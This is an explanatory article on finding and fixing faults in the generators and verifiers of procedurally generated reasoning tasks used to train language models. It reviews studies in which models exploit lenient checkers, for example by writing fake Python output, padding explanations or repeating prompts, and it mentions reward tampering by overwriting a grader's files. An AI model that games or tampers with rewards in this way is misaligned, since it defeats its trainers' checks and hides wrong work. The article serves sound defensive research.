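# Hardening the generators and verifiers of procedurally generated reasoning tasks

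## What a generator and a verifier do, and where they go wrong

A procedurally generated reasoning task consists of two computer programs. The generator writes problems, such as logic puzzles, sums and questions about graphs. The verifier, or checker, reads a response to a problem and returns a score, usually 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers use these tasks to test large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and increasingly to train them, since a generator can write as many problems as a training run needs and nobody has to mark the answers by hand. Collecting problems is expensive by comparison. According to *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026), building one set of mathematics problems, DeepMath-103K, took about $138,000 and 127,000 hours of GPU time.

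The score is only a program's output, so a model can earn a 1 because the problem is broken, the answer key is wrong, the marking code is too lenient, or the model made a lucky guess. Hardening a task means finding and fixing these flaws, as well as those that give a good response no credit.

### From a seed to a reward

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library of more than 100 generators with verifiers, on subjects from algebra and geometry to Sudoku and formal logic. According to its project page, teams at NVIDIA, Meta and Apple have built on the library. Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 text tasks of the same kind, and *TRON* (2026) offers 520 that involve images.

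The introductory example on the project page is a task about counting animals' legs. A user requests ten problems with the seed 42. The seed fixes the random choices, so the same seed and settings produce the same ten problems. The settings, or parameters, control difficulty. For this task, they limit how many kinds of animal appear in a problem and how many there are of each kind. The paper's easy configuration allows 3 to 10 kinds and up to 15 of each, while the hard one allows 20 to 30 kinds and up to 256 of each.

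For the second of the ten problems, the generator picks two sheep and two dogs. It fills in a sentence template to produce the prompt, a question about the legs of "2 sheeps, 2 dogs". It counts four legs per animal and stores the total, 16, as the reference answer. The prompt, the reference answer and a record of the animals picked make up one instance.

The model receives only the prompt. Suppose it replies with two lines of working and concludes that there are 16 legs. Code has to find the answer in that reply before marking it, and prompts usually specify where the answer should go. The training prompt in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) requires the reasoning between one pair of tags and only the final answer between another. *Implment Reward Function for Dataset*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, describes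 a simpler convention in which the final answer follows four hash signs and the code compares that string with the stored one. In our example, the code extracts "16", finds that it equals the reference answer and returns a reward of 1. If the code only compared strings, "16 legs" or "sixteen" would have received 0.

The project's example ends with a small test that gives the verifier the reference answer and checks that the score is 1. The test is useful, but it would still pass if the generator used the wrong number of legs for a dog or the verifier accepted every response.

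### Comparing answers and checking constraints

The leg problem has a single right answer, so the verifier only has to compare the response with it. Many puzzles have several right answers. In Countdown, for instance, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and different calculations may reach it. For such tasks the verifier has to test the proposed solution itself. Zeng and colleagues use both designs. Their sorting task compares the response with the output of a sorting program, while their Sudoku task checks that the submitted grid obeys the rules. The Sudoku generator starts from a complete grid and blanks out cells, and the verifier only checks rows, columns and boxes, so nobody has to write a solver. Checking a solution can also take far less computation than finding one. For example, a short program can confirm that a route visits every point of a network exactly once,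 even though such a route may be very hard to find.

A verifier that compares responses with a stored answer is only as reliable as that answer. A verifier that checks constraints needs no stored answer, but its programmer has to write down every constraint. For example, a Sudoku verifier might test rows, columns and boxes but not check that the digits printed in the puzzle are still in place. It would then accept the same memorised grid for every puzzle of that size.

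Reasoning Gym has three design principles. Every task must be automatically checkable without human judgment, tasks should have large solution spaces, and adjustable parameters must control difficulty so that a training run can move on to harder instances as the model improves. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that large solution spaces favour general strategies over overfitting and mitigate reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by a route the designer did not intend. They state this as a design aim and do not test it. Their experiments measure accuracy, transfer between tasks and the benefit of gradually raising difficulty.

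The claim is plausible for guessing, since nobody completes a full Sudoku by chance. But some of the library's own tasks have few possible answers. The default truth-teller puzzle, with two people, has four, and a task about which objects switch on a detector has three. In the paper's printed example of the detector task, the test case repeats the first line of the evidence, so a model can copy the result from that line. A large solution space also doesn't help against a lenient checker, which would still accept the memorised Sudoku grid.

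### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the variant in which a program checks each response and assigns the reward, instead of a separate model trained to predict human preferences. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant method for improving mathematical reasoning after a model's initial training.

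A common way to turn verdicts into learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several responses to the same prompt; the Reasoning Gym training configuration uses eight. The verifier scores each of them, and the algorithm then computes an advantage for each response, which measures how much better it did than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

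If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. (Some software divides by three instead of four when computing the variance, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.) Training then raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the other three. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so the formula does not distinguish a sound step from a bad one that happened to precede an accepted answer.

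If all four responses earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that this happens whether the responses are all correct or all incorrect. To avoid it, *DAPO* (2025) samples more prompts than it needs and discards those whose responses all earn the same reward, as do Zeng and colleagues. An instance that no model can answer therefore mostly wastes computing time, as long as every response to it scores 0.

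### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. To see how each affects a single update, take the group of four and suppose that only the first response is correct but the verifier also accepts the second. The rewards are now 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the two accepted responses each get an advantage of 1. The wrong response's advantage has risen from −0.58 to 1, so the update now makes that response more likely. The correct response's advantage has fallen from 1.73 to 1, so the update reinforces it less. If the verifier instead rejects the only correct response, all the rewards are 0 and the group provides no training signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, conclude from a survey of 58 studies that the effect over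 a whole training run depends largely on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses that it rejects. If a model gets 20 of 100 responses right and both error rates are 10%, the verifier accepts 18 correct responses and 8 wrong ones. Almost a third of the rewards then go to wrong responses. On hard tasks, where most responses are wrong, even a modest false-positive rate can therefore mean that much of the reward goes to wrong responses.

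Measuring either rate requires knowing which responses are correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines oracle reward as the average reward that a fully correct verifier would give the model's responses. Its experiments use sums from Reasoning Gym, for which such a verifier is easy to build. For messier tasks one may not exist, and defining it requires deciding whether to judge the reasoning as well as the final answer. A program that checks only the final answer cannot catch flawed reasoning. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps also counts as a false positive.

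### Four places where a fault can enter

Gupta and Joshi list four places where errors can enter RLVR: the reference labels, the extraction of answers and the verifier's settings, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model alter the checker. Their list leaves out errors in the problems themselves, which can arise here because a generator's code can have bugs. It is therefore more useful here to look at the instance, the reference answer, the distribution of instances, and the checker, including answer extraction. The examples below are invented unless a source is cited.

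The instance itself can be faulty. For example, a generator might write "A and B add up to 10. What is A?" and store 3, the number it happened to draw, even though the question doesn't determine A. Developers can catch this by running a solver on each instance and keeping only those with a solution, and with exactly one where the verifier expects one. A solver can still miss faulty wording. The shortest-path example printed by Stojanovski and colleagues first asks for a sequence of directions through a grid and then, in its last sentence, for the length of the path. The reference answer is "up right right", so a checker that expects directions would reject 3, although 3 correctly answers the last sentence. A solver that works from the grid would not detect this inconsistency, so somebody has to read the prompts.

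The reference answer can be wrong even when the question is sound. Suppose the leg-counting program uses a table that gives spiders six legs. Every problem with a spider is still clear and solvable, but its reference answer is wrong, so the verifier rejects correct answers and rewards those that make the same mistake. A second solver that does not use the same table exposes the error by disagreeing with the first.

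Faults in the distribution are harder to spot, because each instance passes inspection on its own. If a generator picks whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 at random and the task is to say whether each is prime, the questions and stored answers are all sound. But only 168 of those numbers are prime, so a model that always answers "no" is right 83% of the time. Balancing the answers removes this shortcut, and running simple heuristic programs on a large sample can reveal other shortcuts. Repetition is also a distribution fault, because a model can memorise problems that keep recurring. Developers therefore remove duplicates and test on seeds and parameter settings kept out of training.

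The verifier can also have bugs. If the verifier for the leg problems searches for the reference answer anywhere in the response, a model that lists the numbers from 1 to 100 will pass every instance whose answer lies in that range. Gupta and Joshi report an odder bug in a real verifier, which accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. A strict output format helps by reducing what the code has to interpret. To find the remaining bugs, developers can feed the verifier malformed or random input, compare its verdicts with those of a second implementation, have people and models try to fool it, or test whether equivalent answers get the same verdict. A similar test on whole problems can also find errors outside the verifier. If two versions of a problem must have the same answer but their stored answers differ, at least one stored answer is wrong.

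Always answering "no" and listing every number are shortcuts that the task as written permits, and they earn the reward without the reasoning the designer intended. A model that can write to the grader's files can also overwrite the tests or the recorded score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which a system exploits a mistake in the specification of the reward, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Better generators and verifiers help prevent gaming but do little about tampering, since a model with the right access can overwrite a perfect checker as easily as a bad one. The remedy for tampering is to keep the grader where the model cannot write to it.

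## Which verifier errors damage training

A verifier's error rate is a poor predictor of how much its errors damage training. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and the model still learned to solve 82% of the test sums. In another, the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "python", and the same model solved fewer than 1% after training.

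A verifier error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the problem or the response, such as a keyword, the output format or how close the answer is to the correct one. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so a rate measured before training may soon be out of date. The rates of random errors stay the same throughout training because the model can't influence them.

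### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that all of a verifier's errors are random. A correct response earns a reward of 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is 1 minus the false-negative rate. A wrong response earns 1 only if the verifier wrongly accepts it, so its average reward is the false-positive rate. The gap between these averages is

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

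J is Youden's index. It matters here because GRPO subtracts the group mean from every reward, so raising all the rewards by the same amount would change nothing, and the model learns only from the gap that J measures.

In the earlier example, a model gets 20 of 100 responses right and both error rates are 10%, so J is 0.8. The average reward is 0.26. A correct response earns 0.64 more than that on average, and a wrong one 0.16 less. With a perfect verifier, these differences would be 0.8 and 0.2, so the errors shrink both by a fifth. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors raise from 0.40 to about 0.44. In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses therefore falls from 2.5 to about 1.8. Training still favours correct responses because they are much more likely than wrong ones to earn a reward.

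If J is 0, correct and wrong responses earn rewards equally often, so there is nothing to learn. If J is negative, training favours wrong responses. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed an idealised version of GRPO and concluded that whenever J is positive, the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. Errors only slow training, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The result assumes that the model already solves each problem occasionally. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with random errors, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as predicted.

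Real training runs stop long before they reach that eventual outcome, though, and J alone does not determine how much verifier errors hurt training, even when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report from the same experiments that at a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier.

The damage also depends on whether errors affect a whole group of responses or single ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems. In some runs they reversed all the verdicts in a group with a fixed probability p. Reversing the verdicts flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so on average the advantages are multiplied by (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which again equals J. With p at 20%, the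 average score was within a point of the score from clean training, although the 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better. At 30%, the loss was about two points.

Reversing the verdicts on individual responses did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group reversals and 0.900 for clean training, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs. One likely reason is that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies isolated errors. If all eight responses in a group are correct and the verifier rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. Reversing all eight verdicts would leave the rewards equal and every advantage at zero.

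Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, although J is 0.4 at that error rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

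### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise correct verifier. The task was Reasoning Gym's decimal sums, with three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four responses per problem. They also scored the same responses with the correct verifier. This score, the oracle reward, did not influence training.

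The table shows the percentage of correct responses on 500 new problems after training. Before training, the Qwen model got 20.6% right and the OLMo model 16.2%, with the same sampling settings as in training.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
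| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe three ways verifier errors affect accuracy: a delay, where it rises more slowly but ends near the result of the clean run; a plateau, where it stalls well below that result; and a collapse, where it eventually falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapse. A delay can still leave a large gap. After 500 steps, the OLMo model trained with half its correct answers rejected was 13 points below the clean run.

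Models got around systematic false negatives by finding another way to give the right answer. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Almost no correct answer received a reward at first, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. The OLMo model added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Such workarounds are possible only if the verifier accepts some form of the correct answer. If it rejects every response to one type of problem, the model gets no useful signal from those problems.

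The 10% tolerance, by contrast, stalled learning because almost all the responses in a group came to earn the same reward. Roughly right answers are easier to produce than exact ones, and within about 50 steps the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave.

### Which false positives a model exploits

The models learned different habits from "Certainly" and "python", although both are single words. They opened with "Certainly" and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, but with "python" they wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. In one printed example, that output is about −33, while the right answer is 79.637.

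Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to predict which habits do damage. It is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have had under a correct verifier. In the earlier group of four, the correct response has a true advantage of 1.73 and each wrong response has −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct response and one wrong response therefore has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while one that appears only in wrong responses has −0.58.

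They then trained the OLMo model 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's responses. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce plateaus. For those with a negative one, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was, because a model can drop a rare behavior before the verifier has rewarded it often enough to reinforce it. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial responses, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly and ended with an oracle reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model stopped using it and reached 0.89.

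The same trigger can therefore be harmless for one model and disastrous for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" and learned normally with the faulty verifier. But the numerical tolerance, which only caused a plateau in the main experiments, made this model's accuracy collapse at most settings. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce near misses, so rewarding them created little pressure to improve.

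Whether the tolerance was symmetric also mattered. Cutting the accepted range in half, to only values above the right answer or only values below it, reduced the verifier's false-positive rate at the start of training but gave worse results than the full range, especially for OLMo. Choosing a verifier by its false-positive rate would therefore have led to the worse option. A one-sided range probably teaches the model to aim too high or too low, whereas errors in a symmetric range pull in both directions.

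Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted responses within a certain length range, most runs were only delayed. Errors also do less damage when their trigger is less reliable. When "python" triggered the error 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct verifier for some training steps. When they used it for one step in ten, models that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work, so occasional rewards from the correct verifier can protect accuracy even if they don't remove the trigger.

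The overall pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. This is strong evidence that the form of a verifier error can determine the outcome of training. The experiments cannot show how often verifiers contain such errors in practice, because the researchers introduced the errors deliberately.

### Errors in a real test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring verifier errors. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder on 250 problems, rewarding it either for passing the original tests or for passing the extra ones, with five runs of 400 steps for each reward. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing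 the main comparison and the criteria for judging it before collecting the data.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward, but the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on problems outside the training set. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin set in advance. The share of rewards going to false positives did not grow during this training or in separate 800-step runs with two other small models.

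Zhang concludes that the tests accepted mistakes the models were already making, and that training did not teach new ones. The untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs in most of the recurring cases examined. Unlike writing "python", submitting a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem usually earns no reward on the next.

This is reassuring, but only for small models and short runs. Training improved scores by less than three points with either set of tests, which left little room for a difference to appear, and a gap of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of that gain. The extra tests are also imperfect. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded responses that failed them and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Many of the rest failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or differences in convention.

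### Mistakes that work on many problems

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether the harm depends on one habit being rewarded across problems. They used a model of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. The task has only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the model's exact probability of giving each answer. For every problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, without changing the number of verifier errors.

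Before training, false positives made up about 13% of the accepted responses. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16%, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. The results differ because all the problems train the same parameters. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, while each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the difference disappeared.

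They then tested what this means for repairs. The starting model had learned two kinds of errors that the verifier accepted, a shared wrong answer that passed on every problem and a separate wrong answer for each problem. One patch removed the shared error and another removed all the separate ones. Both blocked the same number of problem–answer pairs, so counting errors would not have distinguished them. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared error fixed and 90.9% with the separate ones fixed. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38 ± 9. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal the difference.

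Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Zhang saw so little damage, but they have not tested the idea on a real language model. Their model is very small and they taught it the mistakes beforehand, so the size of the gap is no guide to larger systems. But the experiment shows that prioritizing repairs by the number of errors can put them in the wrong order.

### The wider evidence

In the studies they surveyed, Gupta and Joshi found much the same pattern as Egashira and colleagues. In one of their examples of an exploitable false positive, models given inductive logic tasks learned to list each example's label instead of finding the rule. They also report that systematic errors a model cannot exploit tend to reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

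Wrong reference answers can be errors of this kind. In a study covered by the survey, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. This matters for generators because a programmer's reference solver may contain the same misconception as the model. Ordinary false negatives also damage training. In another of the surveyed studies, repairing them raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

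The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Most of the defences in the survey have evidence of working against just one kind of error. For instance, statistical corrections, which adjust the training update for known error rates, helped with random errors, but one failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even when it had the true rates.

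### Why the training record is not enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the record of a training run is not guaranteed to reveal exploitable errors. The proof considers a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, called hacks, and a model that follows the exact average update.

Reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses at first and 30% of those are hacks, so 42% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% but the hacked share reaches 60%, only 32% are correct. Moya and colleagues show that the hacked share, q, grows exactly when

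(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

Here g, h and n are the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make correct responses, hacks and rejected responses more likely. The first term measures whether favouring correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. It can be negative, in which case it counteracts hacking. The second term is never negative and grows with q if the directions stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself.

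The impossibility proof compares a case where every response the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards in both cases, so the prompts, responses and updates have the same probability distribution, and no program given only this record can tell the cases apart. A similar argument shows that such a program cannot reliably identify the hacks, or be guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct responses.

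The theorem implies that a defence needs information about correctness from a source other than the verifier, such as a second solver, a human reader or a stricter checker. It does not apply to anyone who knows more about the task than the verifier does. For example, a person who can add will notice a wrong sum that the verifier accepts.

Moya and colleagues propose checking some accepted responses and using the results to steer training away from hacks. Their guarantee requires the checks to cover every hack the model produces and the correction to be strong enough. Partial checking also worked in an experiment where a small Qwen model replaced digits according to rules. The verifier looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When a quarter of accepted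 responses were checked during training, 95.2% of the model's final responses were correct. The model had already seen examples of the hack before this training, so the experiment doesn't show how often models discover such shortcuts themselves.

### What to measure

The most useful measurements come from the model about to be trained. Zhang sampled 16 responses to each problem before training and compared the verdicts of the two test suites. Problems where the original tests accepted more failing programs tended to be those where false positives later earned rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Egashira and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 576 sums to estimate how common their trigger phrases were and whether those phrases correlated with correct answers.

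A designer can do the same with a trusted checker, or by hand on a smaller sample. The false-positive and false-negative rates should be reported separately, because J does not distinguish them. For each false positive, the designer then needs to find what triggered it, how often the model already produces that trigger, how many problems it works on, and whether responses containing it are correct more or less often than average. The designer also needs to check the direction of near misses, because of the one-sided tolerance result. For false negatives, the main thing to check is whether some natural way of writing the correct answer still earns the reward on every type of problem.

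Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested whether measurements made before training predict what goes wrong during it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions by naming the features that mattered. They computed the true quality of every explanation exactly and compared it with scores from deliberately weakened verifiers. Their main measure, selection error, is how often a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half.

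The damage a verifier does to training depends on whether it tends to score too high or too low, as well as on its selection error. A verifier with 30% random noise had a selection error of 0.308, but noise of this kind only diluted the training signal. A verifier that ignored irrelevant features had a lower selection error, 0.208, but it consistently scored explanations too generously. The model learned to pad its explanations, and true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the verifier's score reached 0.940. The direction of the damage was the same in all ten repeat runs, but its size varied too much to predict.

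In one experiment, a verifier that checked only the final decision gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps. The model nearly always got the decision right, so all the responses in a group earned the same reward. A short pilot run can reveal this problem before a full run wastes computing time.

Measurements made before training can miss habits that are still rare in the model's responses, so a designer should repeat the measurements on fresh responses as the model changes. Fuzzing, which feeds a verifier large numbers of unusual inputs, can find errors that the model has not yet triggered. How urgently those errors need fixing depends on how easily the model could learn to trigger them and on how many problems doing so would increase its reward.

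## Checking that an instance is solvable and has one solution

A checker with no bugs can still give misleading rewards if a problem has no solution, or if it has several and the checker accepts only one. Developers can catch both faults with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy every rule in a formal description of the problem.

An instance is solvable if it has at least one solution and uniquely solvable if it has exactly one. A uniquely solvable puzzle is minimal if removing any single clue would allow a second solution. A minimal puzzle can still have more clues than the fewest possible. For example, a Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, but many minimal Sudokus have more.

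### Which verifiers need a unique solution

A verifier that compares responses with one stored answer works only if that answer is the only correct one. Suppose a puzzle has two solutions, the generator stored the first, and a model finds each solution in two of its four attempts. All four responses are correct, but the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives two of the correct responses an advantage of −1 and makes them less likely. The puzzle doesn't indicate which solution the generator stored, so the model can only learn which kinds of solution the generator tends to store.

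Only the part of the solution that the verifier compares has to be unique. A logic puzzle that asks who owns the zebra can have two valid arrangements of the houses, as long as the same person owns the zebra in both. Some tasks cannot have a unique solution. When the task is to colour a map so that neighbouring regions differ, swapping two colours throughout always gives another solution, so comparing answers with a single stored colouring would cause false negatives on every instance.

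A verifier that tests constraints accepts every solution, so the instance only has to be solvable. Extra solutions still affect difficulty, because a Sudoku with very few printed digits has many valid grids and the model only has to find one. If the instance has no solution, any reward for a proposed solution is a false positive. A sound verifier scores every response to such an instance 0, which counts against the model in a test.

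### Three ways to build an instance

The method that takes the least computation is to choose a solution first and write the problem around it. The Sudoku generator described earlier does this when it fills a grid and then blanks out cells. If every clue is true of the chosen solution, the instance is solvable, and the generator doesn't need a solver to confirm it. But the clues may also fit other solutions. Choosing clues at random favours such sets, because a set of clues with two solutions can arise from either solution and so tends to turn up more often than a set with only one.

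Another method is to generate a random instance and then solve it. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 44 tasks, uses this method. Its program picks the parameters, generates a problem, computes its solutions and discards the problem if there are none. This works even when nobody knows how to write a problem around a given solution, but the solver has to run on every candidate, including the discarded ones.

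The third method removes clues from a puzzle that has more than it needs. The generator deletes a clue, uses the solver to check whether the solution is still unique, and puts the clue back if it is not. In *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*, Williams (2026) studies a benchmark of 32,000 Sudokus, with 500 puzzles for every number of clues from 17 to 80. The generator made the puzzles with 24 or more clues by removing digits from full grids in this way. It made the rest by rearranging puzzles from an existing collection and adding correct digits where needed.

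*MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) combines the first and third methods to make zebra puzzles, in which the player works out who lives in which house and what job, pet or hobby each person has. The generator samples a solution and proposes random clues that are true of it. It keeps a clue only if it reduces the number of possible solutions, and stops when one solution remains. It then tries removing each clue in turn. One pass is enough to make the puzzle minimal, because a clue that was necessary alongside all the others is still necessary after some of them are removed.

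As in the shortest-path example, none of these checks would catch faulty wording. Bruun and Smart add irrelevant statements called red herrings, such as the fact that snails are molluscs. One red herring originally mentioned an interest in watching football, while some puzzles included playing football as a hobby to be assigned. Both appeared in about 11% of the puzzles with four houses and five attributes. A reader could easily confuse them, so Bruun and Smart changed the red herring to watching ski jumping.

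### Testing for a second solution

The standard test for uniqueness has three steps:

1. Solve the instance.
2. Add a rule that forbids exactly that solution.
3. Solve again. If the solver finds another solution, the instance is not unique. If it proves that none exists, the instance is unique.

The added rule is called a blocking clause. It requires at least one value to differ from the first solution.

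*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle small enough to check by hand. Every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight." Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." Each of them could be a knight or a knave, so there are four cases to check.

| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's statement | Oliver's statement | Possible? |
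|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False, contradiction | False, contradiction | No |
| Knight | Knave | True, fits | True, contradiction | No |
| Knave | Knight | False, fits | True, fits | Yes |
| Knave | Knave | True, contradiction | False, fits | No |

The first search finds that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. The blocking clause is therefore "Zoey is a knight or Oliver is a knave". It rules out the third row, and the other three already contain contradictions, so the second search fails and the solution is unique.

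If a bug drops Oliver's statement from the prompt, the second and third rows both fit, because Zoey's statement only requires the two characters to be of different types. The second search then finds that Zoey could be a knight and Oliver a knave. Dropping Zoey's statement instead would leave the third and fourth rows, so both statements are necessary and the original puzzle is minimal.

Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles of this kind, with a verifier that compares each response with the stored answer. A full match scores 2 points and a mismatch scores −1.5. If Oliver's statement were missing, a model that gave the other valid solution would score −1.5 for a correct answer. Xie and colleagues state that the generation algorithm guarantees a single answer. This is easy to check because their largest puzzles have eight characters and so only 256 possible assignments.

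The same test works when there are too many possibilities to list. Williams represents a Sudoku with a variable for each combination of cell and digit, which equals 1 if the digit is in that cell and 0 otherwise. If s(i, j) is the digit that the first solution has in row i and column j, the blocking rule is

Σ x(i, j, s(i, j)) ≤ 80

The sum counts the cells in which a new grid agrees with the first solution. It reaches 81 only if the two grids are identical, so the rule excludes only the first solution. The limit could be as low as 77, because two different completed Sudokus always differ in at least four cells. Changing one digit forces another change in the same row and another in the same column, and these changes must form a closed loop.

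A solver can also look for two solutions in a single run and stop as soon as it has both. If every step of the first solve is forced, because a cell has only one possible digit or a digit has only one possible cell, the solution must be unique and no second search is needed. These two rules complete 29,658 of the 32,000 puzzles in Williams's benchmark. If they don't complete a puzzle, it may still have a unique solution, so the generator needs a full search.

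Such checks do find faults. For *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote fourteen logic grid puzzles by hand and found that two of the puzzles they had originally included each had two valid solutions. They describe their check as running a constraint propagator, which repeatedly crosses out impossible values, on the stored solution and confirming that no alternatives remain. Taken literally, this is weaker than the three-step test. A complete solution leaves no alternatives to cross out, whether or not another solution exists, so a reliable check has to start from the clues.

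The same researchers also used puzzles from ZebraLogicBench, a published set of 1,000. They solved the puzzles with a search program and excluded those with more than one solution and those with clues their code could not read. These two groups are worth counting separately, because a sound puzzle can appear to have several solutions if the code misses a clue.

### The impossible river crossings

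*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles and made each puzzle larger until the models failed. In one, River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat had two seats when there were two or three actor-agent pairs and three seats when there were more.

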